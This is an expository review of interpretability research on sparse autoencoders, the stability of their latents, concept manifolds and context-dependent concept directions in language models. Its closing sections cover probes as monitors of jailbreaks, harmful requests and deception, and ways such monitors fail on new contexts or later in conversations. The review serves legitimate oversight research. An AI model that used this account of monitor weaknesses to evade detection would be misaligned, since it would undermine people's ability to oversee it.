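In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). If SAEs found canonical units, a wider dictionary would only add units that a narrower one had missed. They tested this on eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

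Their first method, SAE stitching, copies a latent from a wide dictionary into a narrow one and measures the change in reconstruction error. The error falls if the narrow dictionary lacked the latent's information. If the narrow dictionary already had it, the reconstruction now includes it twice and the error rises. For example, a coffee vector of length 1 comes out with length 2, which raises the squared error from 0 to 1. In that case the researchers replace the old latent with the wide dictionary's versions.

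Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted the latents by decoder direction. For GPT-2, they counted a latent in the larger dictionary (1,536 latents) as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary (768 latents) was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 latents were novel. One of them responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher, so the smaller dictionary was evidently missing something.

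The latents that were not novel are more informative about splitting. Replacing old latents with the wide dictionary's versions lowered the error on average, and fewer latents were active per token. Some of the replacements had split from a single old latent, but others were similar to several old latents, as a latent for blue squares would be similar to one for blue and one for squares. We would expect such combinations if the network had shared directions and the sparsity term merged them.

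The sorting rule is rough for our purposes. A context-specific latent along u + 0.5w counts as a version of the general latent along u, as it does in Peng and colleagues' matching test. If the context contributes more than the concept, as in 0.5u + w, the cosine with u is 0.45 and the latent counts as novel, although it represents the same concept. It would count as a version with the threshold of 0.4 that Leask and colleagues used for Gemma.

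### Decomposing latents into simpler ones

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE reconstructs each direction from a few simpler directions, called meta-latents. For a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents, it had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four to reconstruct each latent's direction.

A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To check such decompositions more widely, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared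 with 20 per cent expected from random guessing.

The meta-SAE accounted for 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. For comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would account for only about 5 per cent of a random vector in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. A dictionary trained on random vectors would account for somewhat more, but 55 per cent still suggests that the latents have a good deal in common. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same width, so the wide dictionary seems to have combined directions that a narrower one represents separately.

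This is evidence against entirely separate encodings, because four vectors at right angles would share no component for a meta-latent to capture. It is weaker evidence against a curve, because points on a curve can also decompose into other points on it. On our circle, the vector at 30 degrees is about 0.87 times the vector at 0 degrees plus 0.5 times the vector at 90 degrees.

The decomposition also doesn't show what the network does with the parts. Shi and colleagues point out that a meta-SAE reconstructs the dictionary's weights and involves no activations or interventions. Fodor and Pylyshyn would add that *scientist* and *German* are properties of Einstein, not constituents of a thought about him. Ideally, a context-specific latent, such as the one for "the" in mathematical writing, would decompose into one meta-latent for "the" in every kind of text and another for mathematics.

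### Changing only the random seed

An SAE's weights start at random values determined by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Both had about 33,000 latents and received the same activation vectors, in the same order, from an MLP of the small model Pythia 160M.

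"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" compares dictionaries trained from different random seeds. It pairs each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity. A latent counts as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both lead to the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this test, 42 per cent of latents were shared. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of a typical dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries. Two dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B had 30 per cent of their latents in common.

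The latents without a close match were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of U.S. Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.1, responded to characters embedded in longer words.

Earlier researchers had found much more agreement. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, and Leask and colleagues found a close match for 94 per cent of the latents in a GPT-2 dictionary of 3,072. Differences in method explain at least part of this gap. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries get wider, and that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agree more than TopK SAEs. Allowing more active latents also lowered agreement, but in Peng and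 colleagues' experiments it brought back the general latent for words beginning with "a", so restoring general latents this way may make dictionaries agree less.

The network is the same in every run, so the seed can only affect the dictionary. But two dictionaries can have no matching latents and still represent the same information. Suppose a concept's vectors point in all directions in a plane. One dictionary could have latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each can reconstruct any point in the plane exactly with at most two active latents. The nearest latents in the two dictionaries have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so by the usual threshold none of them match.

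Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for this pattern in 96 TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each latent, they calculated the share of the other 95 dictionaries that contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The average share was about 75 per cent. Many latents recurred in nearly every dictionary, while a smaller group recurred in almost none.

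The latents that rarely recurred fired on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones. Switching off four of them damaged the reconstruction less than switching off one stable latent. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents. When the researchers built new dictionaries from the most stable latents of several runs and trained them briefly, the dictionaries reconstructed nearly as well as an ordinary SAE.

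The directions of the unstable latents together covered similar parts of the activation space in different runs. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different seeds often lead to different descriptions of the same region, as in the plane. But the region is large, with an effective dimension of about 60 per cent of the whole space, and has room for many concepts. So we can't tell from this result which unstable latents are alternative versions of one another.

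Agreement between runs is also less informative if the runs are not independent. Martin-Linares and Ling carried encoder directions over from one round of training to the next, so their core latents persist partly because of the training procedure.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Another control is to randomise the weights of the language model itself. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model described each sampled latent and then had to identify, from that description, which marked tokens had activated the latent.

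The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, but the random versions of the smallest model did worse than the trained one. In a further control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance. The SAEs therefore seem to need only a consistent vector for each token, which a network has before training.

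Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. In the random models, latents in every layer responded to only one or a few tokens. The dictionaries therefore differed in a way that the scores hardly reflected.

Shi and colleagues describe a related experiment by Korznikov and others, who kept the trained language model but restricted what the SAE could learn, for example by fixing its decoder directions at their random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and did about as well as normal ones in one test of editing facts. But in another group's test on the sentences about Mary and John, a dictionary with random decoder directions was much worse at controlling the model's answer.

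A clear label for a context-specific latent is therefore poor evidence that the network has learned a context-specific encoding. Even with random weights, attention mixes the vectors of neighbouring tokens, so "the" in a mathematics paper would get a somewhat different vector from "the" in a novel. A more direct control for splitting would be to count the latents for "the" in a trained model and in a copy with random weights. If the random copy had nearly as many, the hundred versions that Bricken and colleagues found would be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

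### Concepts that lie on a curve

The days of the week form a circle rather than lying along a single direction. Shi and colleagues recount work by Engels and others, who found this circle and a similar one for the months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the circular part of a layer's activations had most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. GPT-2 small also had clean circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly, so a clean circle doesn't guarantee that the model can use it.

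The most detailed case is a counting task. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters the line already has. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of 10 million latents, trained with a relative of the SAE, to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They found ten latents for the character count. One fired at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and two were active for most counts.

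The researchers then averaged the model's vectors for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, known as a feature manifold, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variance. The ten latents lie at intervals along the curve, and mixtures of neighbouring latents approximate the points in between. Anyone who looked only at the dictionary might have thought the model sorts lines into ten overlapping length categories.

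To check that the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues took a prompt with 42 characters on its last line and replaced the six-dimensional part of the vectors with the average for a different count, which changed the model's prediction about the line break. Deleting this part substantially worsened the model's predictions only when the next token should have been a line break.

A linear probe could predict the count with an R² of 0.985, even though the counts don't lie on a straight line. Some of the counting latents also split by context, responding to a given count only for certain line widths, so a curve and context-dependence can evidently occur together.

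An SAE could in principle use any number of latents to represent a single curve. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents increased from 4 to 8, 24 and beyond, because each latent could cover a shorter arc more precisely. A wide dictionary might therefore use its latents for ever finer pieces of a curve that occurs often in the data and miss rarer concepts.

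How quickly an SAE discovers new features as it widens depends on two rates. Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on each feature is proportional to n^−β when the feature has n latents. If β is smaller than α, the number of features that an SAE of width N discovers grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, both within the range of rough estimates, the exponent is 0.7, so doubling the width yields about 62 per cent more features instead of 100 per cent. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features.

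However, the circle in these experiments had a fixed radius. When Michaud and colleagues let the strength of the feature vary, the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along it. The same effect made separate latents for a concept and its context worthwhile once the context part varied in strength. For six dimensions the limit would be twelve latents, so the ten counting latents are also within it.

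Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs that public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B split features very finely, which should produce latents with almost the same direction. Few latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one dictionary where they examined such pairs, the neighbour never fired. They regard the question as open for real SAEs because nobody knows the true frequencies or shapes of a model's features.

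More recent measurements show that dictionaries do use many more latents for a curve than it has dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curves for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. By their definition, an SAE captures a curve if the same small group of latents reconstructs every point on it. On artificial data with known curves, SAEs came closest to this when about four latents were active per input. With fewer active latents, separate latents covered separate pieces of the curve, while with many more, each point activated a redundant mixture.

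Shi and colleagues report that SAEs of five designs mostly produced redundant mixtures in Llama. The reconstruction of a curve kept improving as latents were added well beyond the number its dimensions would require. Decoder directions from different training runs agreed poorly overall but better within a single curve. This is more specific evidence that the same structure can be divided in different ways than a region that fills most of the space would be.

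Grouping the pieces by decoder direction failed for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping them by whether they tend to fire together or separately worked better. This may also help with context-specific latents, since latents for the same word in different kinds of text should almost never fire on the same token. But many unrelated latents also never fire together, so a researcher would need some further reason to put two latents in the same group.

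The distinction between a curve and a set of directions isn't sharp. Most of the dictionaries had latents for particular decades and others for the final digits of years, so 1987 could be a combination of *1980s* and *ends in 7*. Prieto and others obtained a circle of months by compressing twelve correlated features into fewer dimensions. A circle in the activations could therefore come from twelve separate features that the network has had to compress in the same way.

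### When the network itself has merged features

Correlated features make it hard to say that a dictionary is wrong. In tests with artificial data, researchers start with a list of features and check whether the SAE recovers them. Shi and colleagues observe that a network trained on data with those features may merge the correlated ones. If it does, a dictionary with a merged latent differs from the list but describes the network correctly.

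Suppose coffee and cups usually appear together in the training data, and a small network represents both with the same vector m. Coffee alone gives m, a cup alone gives m, and a cup with coffee gives 2m. A dictionary with a single latent along m describes this network correctly, even though the data have two features. If the network instead represents coffee and cups along separate directions, the merged latent is an error introduced by the dictionary, as in feature hedging.

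The same reasoning applies to splitting. If the network encodes coffee in cafés and coffee on farms separately, two latents for coffee are accurate even if our list of features has only one entry for it. In most of the toy experiments on absorption and hedging, researchers made the vectors by adding up the features on their list, so the list was correct by construction. A real language model's vectors aren't built from our list, so the list may be wrong.

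We can sometimes settle this by examining the activation vectors. If the network has fully merged coffee and cups, no probe can distinguish coffee alone from a cup alone, because both have the same vector. If a probe can distinguish them on new examples, the network has kept some difference that the dictionary left out, although the network may not use that difference.

### Intervening on the shared part

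A more decisive test would change the shared part of a concept and leave the context parts alone. A researcher could average the coffee vectors from several contexts, as we did for Smolensky's example. She could then remove the component along the average direction in a context left out of the average, and check whether the model still continued the text as if it were about coffee.

If the network has a shared direction for coffee, removing it from a coffee vector in a new context should do much more damage than removing the same amount of some other direction. If the encodings are separate, most of the vector should survive the removal. The result could still mislead a researcher, because the context part of a coffee vector occurs only with coffee, and later layers might recognise coffee from that part alone. She should also add the shared part by itself to text without coffee. If the model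 then treats the text as being about coffee, in settings as different as a café and a farm, the shared part is enough for the model to recognise coffee.

She could also swap only the context parts, giving the café coffee the context part from the farm. If the two coffees share a direction, the model should still write about coffee but make predictions that suit a farm.

A curve requires a different intervention. If the days of the week are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre. A vector like that would rarely have occurred during training. Moving along the circle avoids the problem. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly.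 They suggest that steering with a single latent often fails because it pushes the vector off the curve.

Removing the S component from the "short" latent was an intervention of this kind. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that the ten or more latents that recorded the order of Mary and John in GPT-2 have distinct roles in the model. If swapping one of these latents for another doesn't change the answer, there is little reason to attribute the split to the network.

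Interventions also matter because the size of a component is a poor guide to its effect. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on a part of the activations closely tied to the words a model is about to produce. This part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of a typical concept vector, but swapping it between two concepts brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping everything else. A shared part could be similarly small and still produce most of the effect, so we can't dismiss one because the context parts are larger.

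### What makes several patterns one concept

Lormand asked what would make Smolensky's different coffee patterns count as patterns for the same thing. A researcher with eleven San Francisco latents faces the same question. If a concept is a set of inputs, as Zhang and colleagues propose, the latents belong together if they jointly cover the passages about San Francisco. This rule is workable for sorting latents, but it depends on a set of inputs that we choose. By the same rule, we could define a concept that combines San Francisco and base64, and the dictionary would cover it equally well.

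Zhang and colleagues also prove that if a group of ReLU latents all fire on two vectors, they all fire on every vector between the two. This limits how a dictionary can mark a concept through latents that must all fire together. If coffee is (1, 0) in a café and (0, 1) on a farm, and tea is (0.5, 0.5), any group that fires on both kinds of coffee also fires on tea. As with the microfeatures, a later unit that responds to either kind of coffee could still separate coffee from tea.

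A shared direction is the common marker that Lormand wanted, provided that other concepts lack it and later layers respond to it. A curve is closer to the chain of similar patterns he suggested. The latents for 10 and 140 characters have no inputs in common, but a series of latents, each overlapping with the next, connects them. Lormand worried that such a chain for coffee would also include tea and cocoa. In the counting task, we have a better reason to end the chain where the curve ends, because the model operates on the curve as a whole. Some attention heads detect that the end of the line is near by rotating the curve for the current count to line it up with the curve for the line width.

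Separate encodings have neither a marker nor a chain, so they could belong together only if later layers respond to them in the same way. We could test for this by introducing coffee in an unfamiliar setting, such as a spacecraft. A model with a shared direction could immediately apply what it learned about coffee in other settings, while a model with separate encodings would have nothing connecting the new pattern to the old ones.

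## How well one direction serves a concept across contexts

A researcher who suspects that a dictionary has split a concept can test the concept without the dictionary, by collecting labelled text from several contexts and checking whether a direction that works in one also works in the others. Studies from 2026 that took this approach seem to disagree. In one, a single direction detects harmful requests fairly well, whatever their style. In another, the best direction for getting a model to mention a concept differs almost entirely from one passage to the next.

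### One shared direction and a residual for each context

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces CARE, a method that learns a shared direction for a concept and, for each context, a residual direction at right angles to the shared one. To score a passage, CARE projects its activation vector onto the shared direction and onto the residual for the passage's context, then adds the results. For a passage from an unfamiliar context, CARE can use the shared direction alone.

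The researchers tested CARE on three concepts in four fairly small models. For grammatical number, the contexts were short phrases like "The grandfather" and longer ones like "The grandfather that the father visits". For harmful requests, the contexts were direct requests and requests disguised, for example, as role-play. For toxic statements, the contexts were the eight demographic groups the statements were about.

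For the first two concepts, Karlekar and colleagues deliberately made the context misleading. In the training data, 95 per cent of the harmful requests were disguised and 95 per cent of the harmless ones were direct, so a probe could do well just by detecting disguises. They then tested the directions on requests whose style was unrelated to harm, and on requests where the training pattern was reversed.

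The table gives the percentage of correct answers in two of the models. The last column gives the likelihood of the original kind of answer, such as a refusal, divided by the likelihood of the opposite kind, both measured after steering along the direction. A value below 1 means that the steering worked.

| | Same connection as in training | No connection | Reverse connection | Steering, no connection |
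|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm, Gemma 2B** | | | | |
| Logistic regression (ordinary probe) | 94.5 | 70.8 | 46.5 | 0.33 |
| Difference between class averages | 94.7 | 69.3 | 44.0 | 0.012 |
| CARE, shared direction | 91.0 | 86.8 | 81.5 | 0.008 |
| CARE, shared direction and residual | 96.7 | 70.4 | 43.4 | 0.007 |
| **Number, GPT-2** | | | | |
| Logistic regression (ordinary probe) | 93.2 | 56.6 | 19.2 | 22.3 |
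| Difference between class averages | 93.3 | 50.0 | 6.0 | 0.72 |
| CARE, shared direction | 99.4 | 90.9 | 84.5 | 8.91 |
| CARE, shared direction and residual | 99.7 | 92.0 | 85.9 | 2.22 |

The ordinary probe for harm mostly learned to detect disguises. A probe would learn from the misleading connection between disguise and harm even if Gemma encoded harm the same way in both styles, so this result is not evidence that the encoding differs. The shared direction was still right 81.5 per cent of the time when the connection was reversed, so Gemma has a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests in both styles.

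The shared direction also worked on new material. On WildGuard, a separate collection of prompts, its accuracy was 79.7 per cent, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best method other than CARE. For toxicity, the researchers tested it on five demographic groups that were not in the training data, at three combinations of model and layer, and it was the most accurate method in 11 of the 15 cases. But in one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, its accuracy on harmful requests fell from 95.9 to 44.5 per cent when the connection was reversed.

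Adding the residual made detection in Gemma much worse on the shifted requests, probably because the residual encoded how often requests in each style were harmful in the training data. But adding it generally helped with steering.

CARE's shared direction corresponds roughly to f(coffee), the shared part of the coffee vectors, and each residual corresponds roughly to h(coffee,c), the context part. Karlekar and colleagues prove that CARE recovers both parts in a simple statistical model where the deviations between contexts average to zero, which was also our convention for h.

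However, CARE gives every shared direction and every residual a length of 1, so we can't use it to measure how much of a concept is shared. Suppose coffee contributes u + 0.5w₁ in one context and u + 0.5w₂ in another, and the cosine between them is 0.8. Even if CARE found u, w₁ and w₂ exactly, its combined directions would be u + w₁ and u + w₂, with a cosine of 0.5. The result would be the same if the context parts were ten times smaller. CARE also can't represent a context that only lengthens or shortens coffee's contribution, because that difference lies along the shared direction.

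A better test of whether the residuals matter is to swap them, so that each passage gets the residual for the wrong context. Karlekar and colleagues tried this with artificial concepts added to real GPT-2 activations. Swapping barely changed accuracy when only the shared direction carried the concept, but greatly lowered it when the two contexts had conflicting directions.

### Reading a concept and writing it

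In GPT-2, when grammatical number was unrelated to phrase length, the difference between class averages detected number no better than guessing, yet it could steer the model to the opposite verb form. The shared direction detected number well but failed to steer the model.

The best direction for reading a concept out of an activation vector can differ from the best one for writing it in. Suppose coffee always contributes (1, 3) and formal language adds some multiple of (0, 1). The direction (1, 0) is ideal for reading coffee because formality doesn't affect it. If we instead take the dot product with (1, 3), informal text about coffee gives 10, but text with no coffee and a formality of 4 gives 12. To write coffee in, we should add (1, 3), since later layers may use both numbers. The reading and writing directions have a cosine of 0.32, even though coffee's vector is the same in every context.

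The difference between class averages in GPT-2 is probably a mixture of this kind. It should contain the model's vector for grammatical number and a large amount of whatever distinguishes long phrases from short ones. The length component makes the difference useless for detecting number, but the number vector may still change the verb.

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented things, with questions like "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onward, a linear probe perfectly separated the real things from the invented ones, yet the model often made up an answer. The researchers then built a direction for refusing to answer from the output weights of words such as "cannot", and measured the angle between it and the probe's direction.

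The two detection directions, one from activations and one from output weights, had cosines of −0.06 and 0.12 with the refusal direction. Adding the first to the model's activations made the model invent more answers. Turning the second by 15 degrees towards the refusal direction worked much better. Refusals rose from 40 to 73 per cent for obviously invented names and from 13 to 60 per cent for more plausible ones, and the model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions.

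This is an imperfect example of reading and writing a single concept, because representing that Norlandia doesn't exist is different from declining to answer, and a model could represent both without connecting them. A more useful result is that the two detection directions had a cosine of only 0.11, although both separated real from invented things almost perfectly. Two researchers could therefore find very different directions for a concept in different contexts just because many directions work. To show that the concept's direction changes between contexts, they would need to test each direction in the context where the other was found.

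Galeone and colleagues also found that the cosine between a detection direction and a control direction doesn't predict whether a behaviour is easy to steer. Llama 3.2 1B had a similarly low cosine (0.20), but without any steering it refused to answer any question about invented things.

### The most effective direction in each passage

Shafran and Geva (2026) provide the strongest evidence of context-dependence in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. They calculated the best direction for writing a concept separately for each passage, using 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. For each concept, they listed the tokens that occurred in texts about it but not in neutral texts. Then, for each of eight neutral passages, they calculated which small change to the activation vector would most consistently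 favour the listed tokens over the others.

In early layers, the eight directions for a concept were nearly at right angles. They were more similar in later layers, but in most of the models their average cosine stayed below 0.2. The researchers also applied each direction in a different passage and measured its alignment there, which is the correlation between how much it changed each token's score and whether that token was on the list. Its alignment was roughly 10 to 40 per cent of that achieved by the best direction for the new passage, and less in the earliest layers.

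The cosine between such directions can be low even if the model always uses the same direction for coffee. Suppose an activation vector has three entries, the model's scores for "coffee", "tea" and "wheat" as the next word. In a café passage, "coffee" and "tea" each have a probability of one half, and in a farm passage, "coffee" and "wheat" do. The most effective way to make "coffee" more likely in the café passage is to raise its score and lower the score for "tea", which is the direction (1, −1, 0). In the farm passage, it is (1, 0, −1). The cosine between these directions is 0.5, even though the score for "coffee" is the first entry in both passages.

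In this example, the farm direction would work just as well in the café, because it also raises "coffee" relative to "tea". Competing words alone therefore can't explain the poor results after moving real directions. Part of the reason may be that different words express a concept in different places. After "a double", "espresso" might be a likely next word but "coffee" might not, so a direction that raises only "coffee" wouldn't help. Later layers may also process the same change differently in different passages, which would be a more interesting kind of context-dependence.

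These results are compatible with those for CARE. CARE's shared direction is used to detect whether a concept is present, and it can work in every context as long as the concept contributes enough along it. Shafran and Geva's directions depend on everything the model does between that layer and its output, including which words are already likely. They also used neutral passages, so they measured how to introduce a concept where it was absent. The vectors for coffee in text about coffee could still have a large shared part.

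A fixed direction can steer a model in many passages, so the directions that are effective in each passage must have something in common. Shafran and Geva trained probes that could use only the 128 directions to which the model's output was most sensitive on average. The median steering score was between 17 per cent (Llama) and 118 per cent (Gemma) higher than with ordinary probes. Median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent, so a direction that compromises between detection and steering loses little accuracy.

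During training, a concept can remain easy for a probe to read after the model's predictions have become less sensitive to it. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 concepts through the training of two Pythia models. At each stage, they measured how much of the gradient of the loss (the direction in which a small change would alter the loss fastest) lay in the directions that a probe used for the concept. For parts of speech, this share reached a clear peak early in training and then declined, while probe performance usually kept improving.

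### How contexts move a concept

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, come closest to measuring the interaction term directly. They put about 1,000 words into templates such as "Thinking of the following concept: coffee" and "Thinking of a typical situation involving coffee". For each word, they subtracted its vector in the first, neutral template from its vector in the second. If the interaction were zero, every word would shift by the same vector, equal to the difference between the templates' own contributions.

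In every model, the direction of the shift varied from word to word. The spread that Hu and colleagues report implies that a typical shift was about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, so roughly 40 to 60 per cent of its squared length lay along that direction. The template therefore had a substantial effect common to all words and a comparably large effect that depended on the word.

The second effect was partly predictable. Shifts were more consistent in direction for concrete words than for abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, though these correlations were fairly weak. The researchers could also use similarities between words' shifts in Qwen2.5 7B to predict shifts in Llama, Ministral and Gemma models better than chance.

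Relationships among a single concept's vectors were also similar across models. Hu and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia sentences for each of 40 words and compared each word's vectors across its sentences. If two sentences gave similar vectors in one model, they tended to do so in another. At matching depths, the agreement was above 0.7 for most pairs of models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The researchers suggest that concepts can be both stable and flexible because the relations among the vectors remain consistent even as the vectors move. This kind of stability differs from that of a fixed constituent. For example, coffee in a cup, in a can and on a tree might form a triangle in one model's activation space and a rotated copy of it in another's. The agreement would be perfect whether the three vectors had a large shared part or none. The researchers' measure subtracts the average vector first,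 so the size of f(coffee) has no effect on the result.

### SAE latents as detectors

If SAE latents matched a model's own concepts, a detector based on a few of them might work better in new contexts than an ordinary probe, which can pick up anything that correlates with the concept in its training examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on only the latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, and compared them with probes trained on the full activation vectors. They also tried small training sets, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. Adding the SAE probes to a researcher's set of methods gave no consistent improvement in any of these conditions.

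The researchers also changed the test examples for eight tasks, for instance by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression on these changed examples. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English, meaning that it scored a random sentence with the phrase above a random sentence without it 99 per cent of the time. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the latent didn't fire on the phrase, and its AUC fell to 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

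The label "mentions of living rooms" would therefore be too broad for this latent, just as "coffee" would be for a latent that fires only in cafés. Gemma may still have a direction for living rooms that works in both languages. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried removing irrelevant latents, but this raised the AUC on the French sentences by only 0.024, so the main problem was that the relevant latent did not carry over to French.

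In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared linear probes with SAE latents as detectors of harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained the detectors on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and tested them on other jailbreaks, with requests from different datasets. A linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 even on the new jailbreaks. The best single latents could not fit even the training examples. Probes on about 20 latents fitted the training examples well but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed about half of that gap.

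Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions to test what information the dictionary had lost altogether. The AUC was only 0.002 lower than with the original vectors on familiar kinds of request, but 0.048 lower on new kinds. As in the first-letter experiments, the network contained information that the dictionary did not make available.

They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, or that the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the test is weak evidence of how well SAEs decompose activations, because even a perfect dictionary might not lead to detectors that generalise better than ordinary probes. His objection is sound for the comparison between a few latents and a probe, but it doesn't apply to the result for reconstructions,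 since a perfect dictionary would reconstruct the activations without loss.

According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the comparison across 113 tasks is unfair to SAEs because it uses the same layer for every task. The model might represent a concept with a few features at one layer but many at another, which would hurt a probe limited to a few latents much more than one that can use the whole vector.

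Newer results are similar. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) trains dictionaries that agree better between random seeds, but its detectors score about the same as those from the best SAEs on Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks. Zhang and colleagues also found a gap for images, where a linear classifier reached an F1 score of 0.998, compared with 0.897 for the best combination of TopK latents, although the classifier received more supervision from labels. Good scores can also be misleading, because dictionaries with fixed random parts, which scored almost as well as normal ones for interpretability, do well at such tasks too. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that these dictionaries have tens of thousands of latents, so some will match a concept by chance.

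*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that ordinary probes can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts when a model has more concepts than dimensions. Suppose that coffee, tea and cafés have directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, and we train a probe to detect coffee using text about coffee in a café and text about tea in a café. The difference between the two is the coffee direction minus the tea direction, which separates them perfectly. But text about both coffee and tea at home falls exactly on the boundary, because the two contributions cancel. The probe fails even though coffee's direction has not changed. The paper suggests working out which few concepts best explain each new vector, instead of applying a fixed probe or encoder.

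### Monitoring and steering in new contexts

A high score on new examples from familiar contexts is poor evidence that a detector will work elsewhere, as the ordinary probe for harm in Gemma 2B shows. The researcher who trained a deception probe on business negotiations should therefore collect honest and deceptive examples from several other settings, such as medical advice and computer programming. She should include similar numbers of each in every setting, so that the probe can't use the setting to predict deception. She can then hold out each setting in turn, train the probe on the rest, and test it on the one held out.

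If the probe passes, a single shared direction is the sensible choice for monitoring, because nobody can prepare a residual for a context that hasn't come up. Adding the residual can hurt even when the context is known. On WildGuard, it lowered CARE's accuracy from 79.7 to 64.7 per cent. SAE latents are more useful for checking the examples. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating their harmful and harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, then discovered that only the harmless set contained questions. An ordinary probe could have learned to rely on this difference without anyone noticing.

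Contexts can also change while a monitor is running. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model may represent a statement as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This affects statements relevant to the conversation much more than general knowledge. The direction might track something like "true according to this conversation", as the Othello network tracked "my stone" instead of "black stone". Either way, testing a truth detector only on opening messages does not show whether it can be trusted later in the conversation.

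A direction that detects a concept may not control it, so steering needs separate tests. For each concept, Shafran and Geva took the difference between class averages and added it to activations in 16,000 ordinary passages. The effect was 84 per cent smaller where the output was insensitive to movement along that direction, and 95 per cent smaller where the concept's words were very unlikely or already almost certain. Adding the direction could even make the concept's words less likely if it was badly aligned with them. Steering more strongly doesn't reliably help, because the model's text becomes less fluent before many new words become possible.

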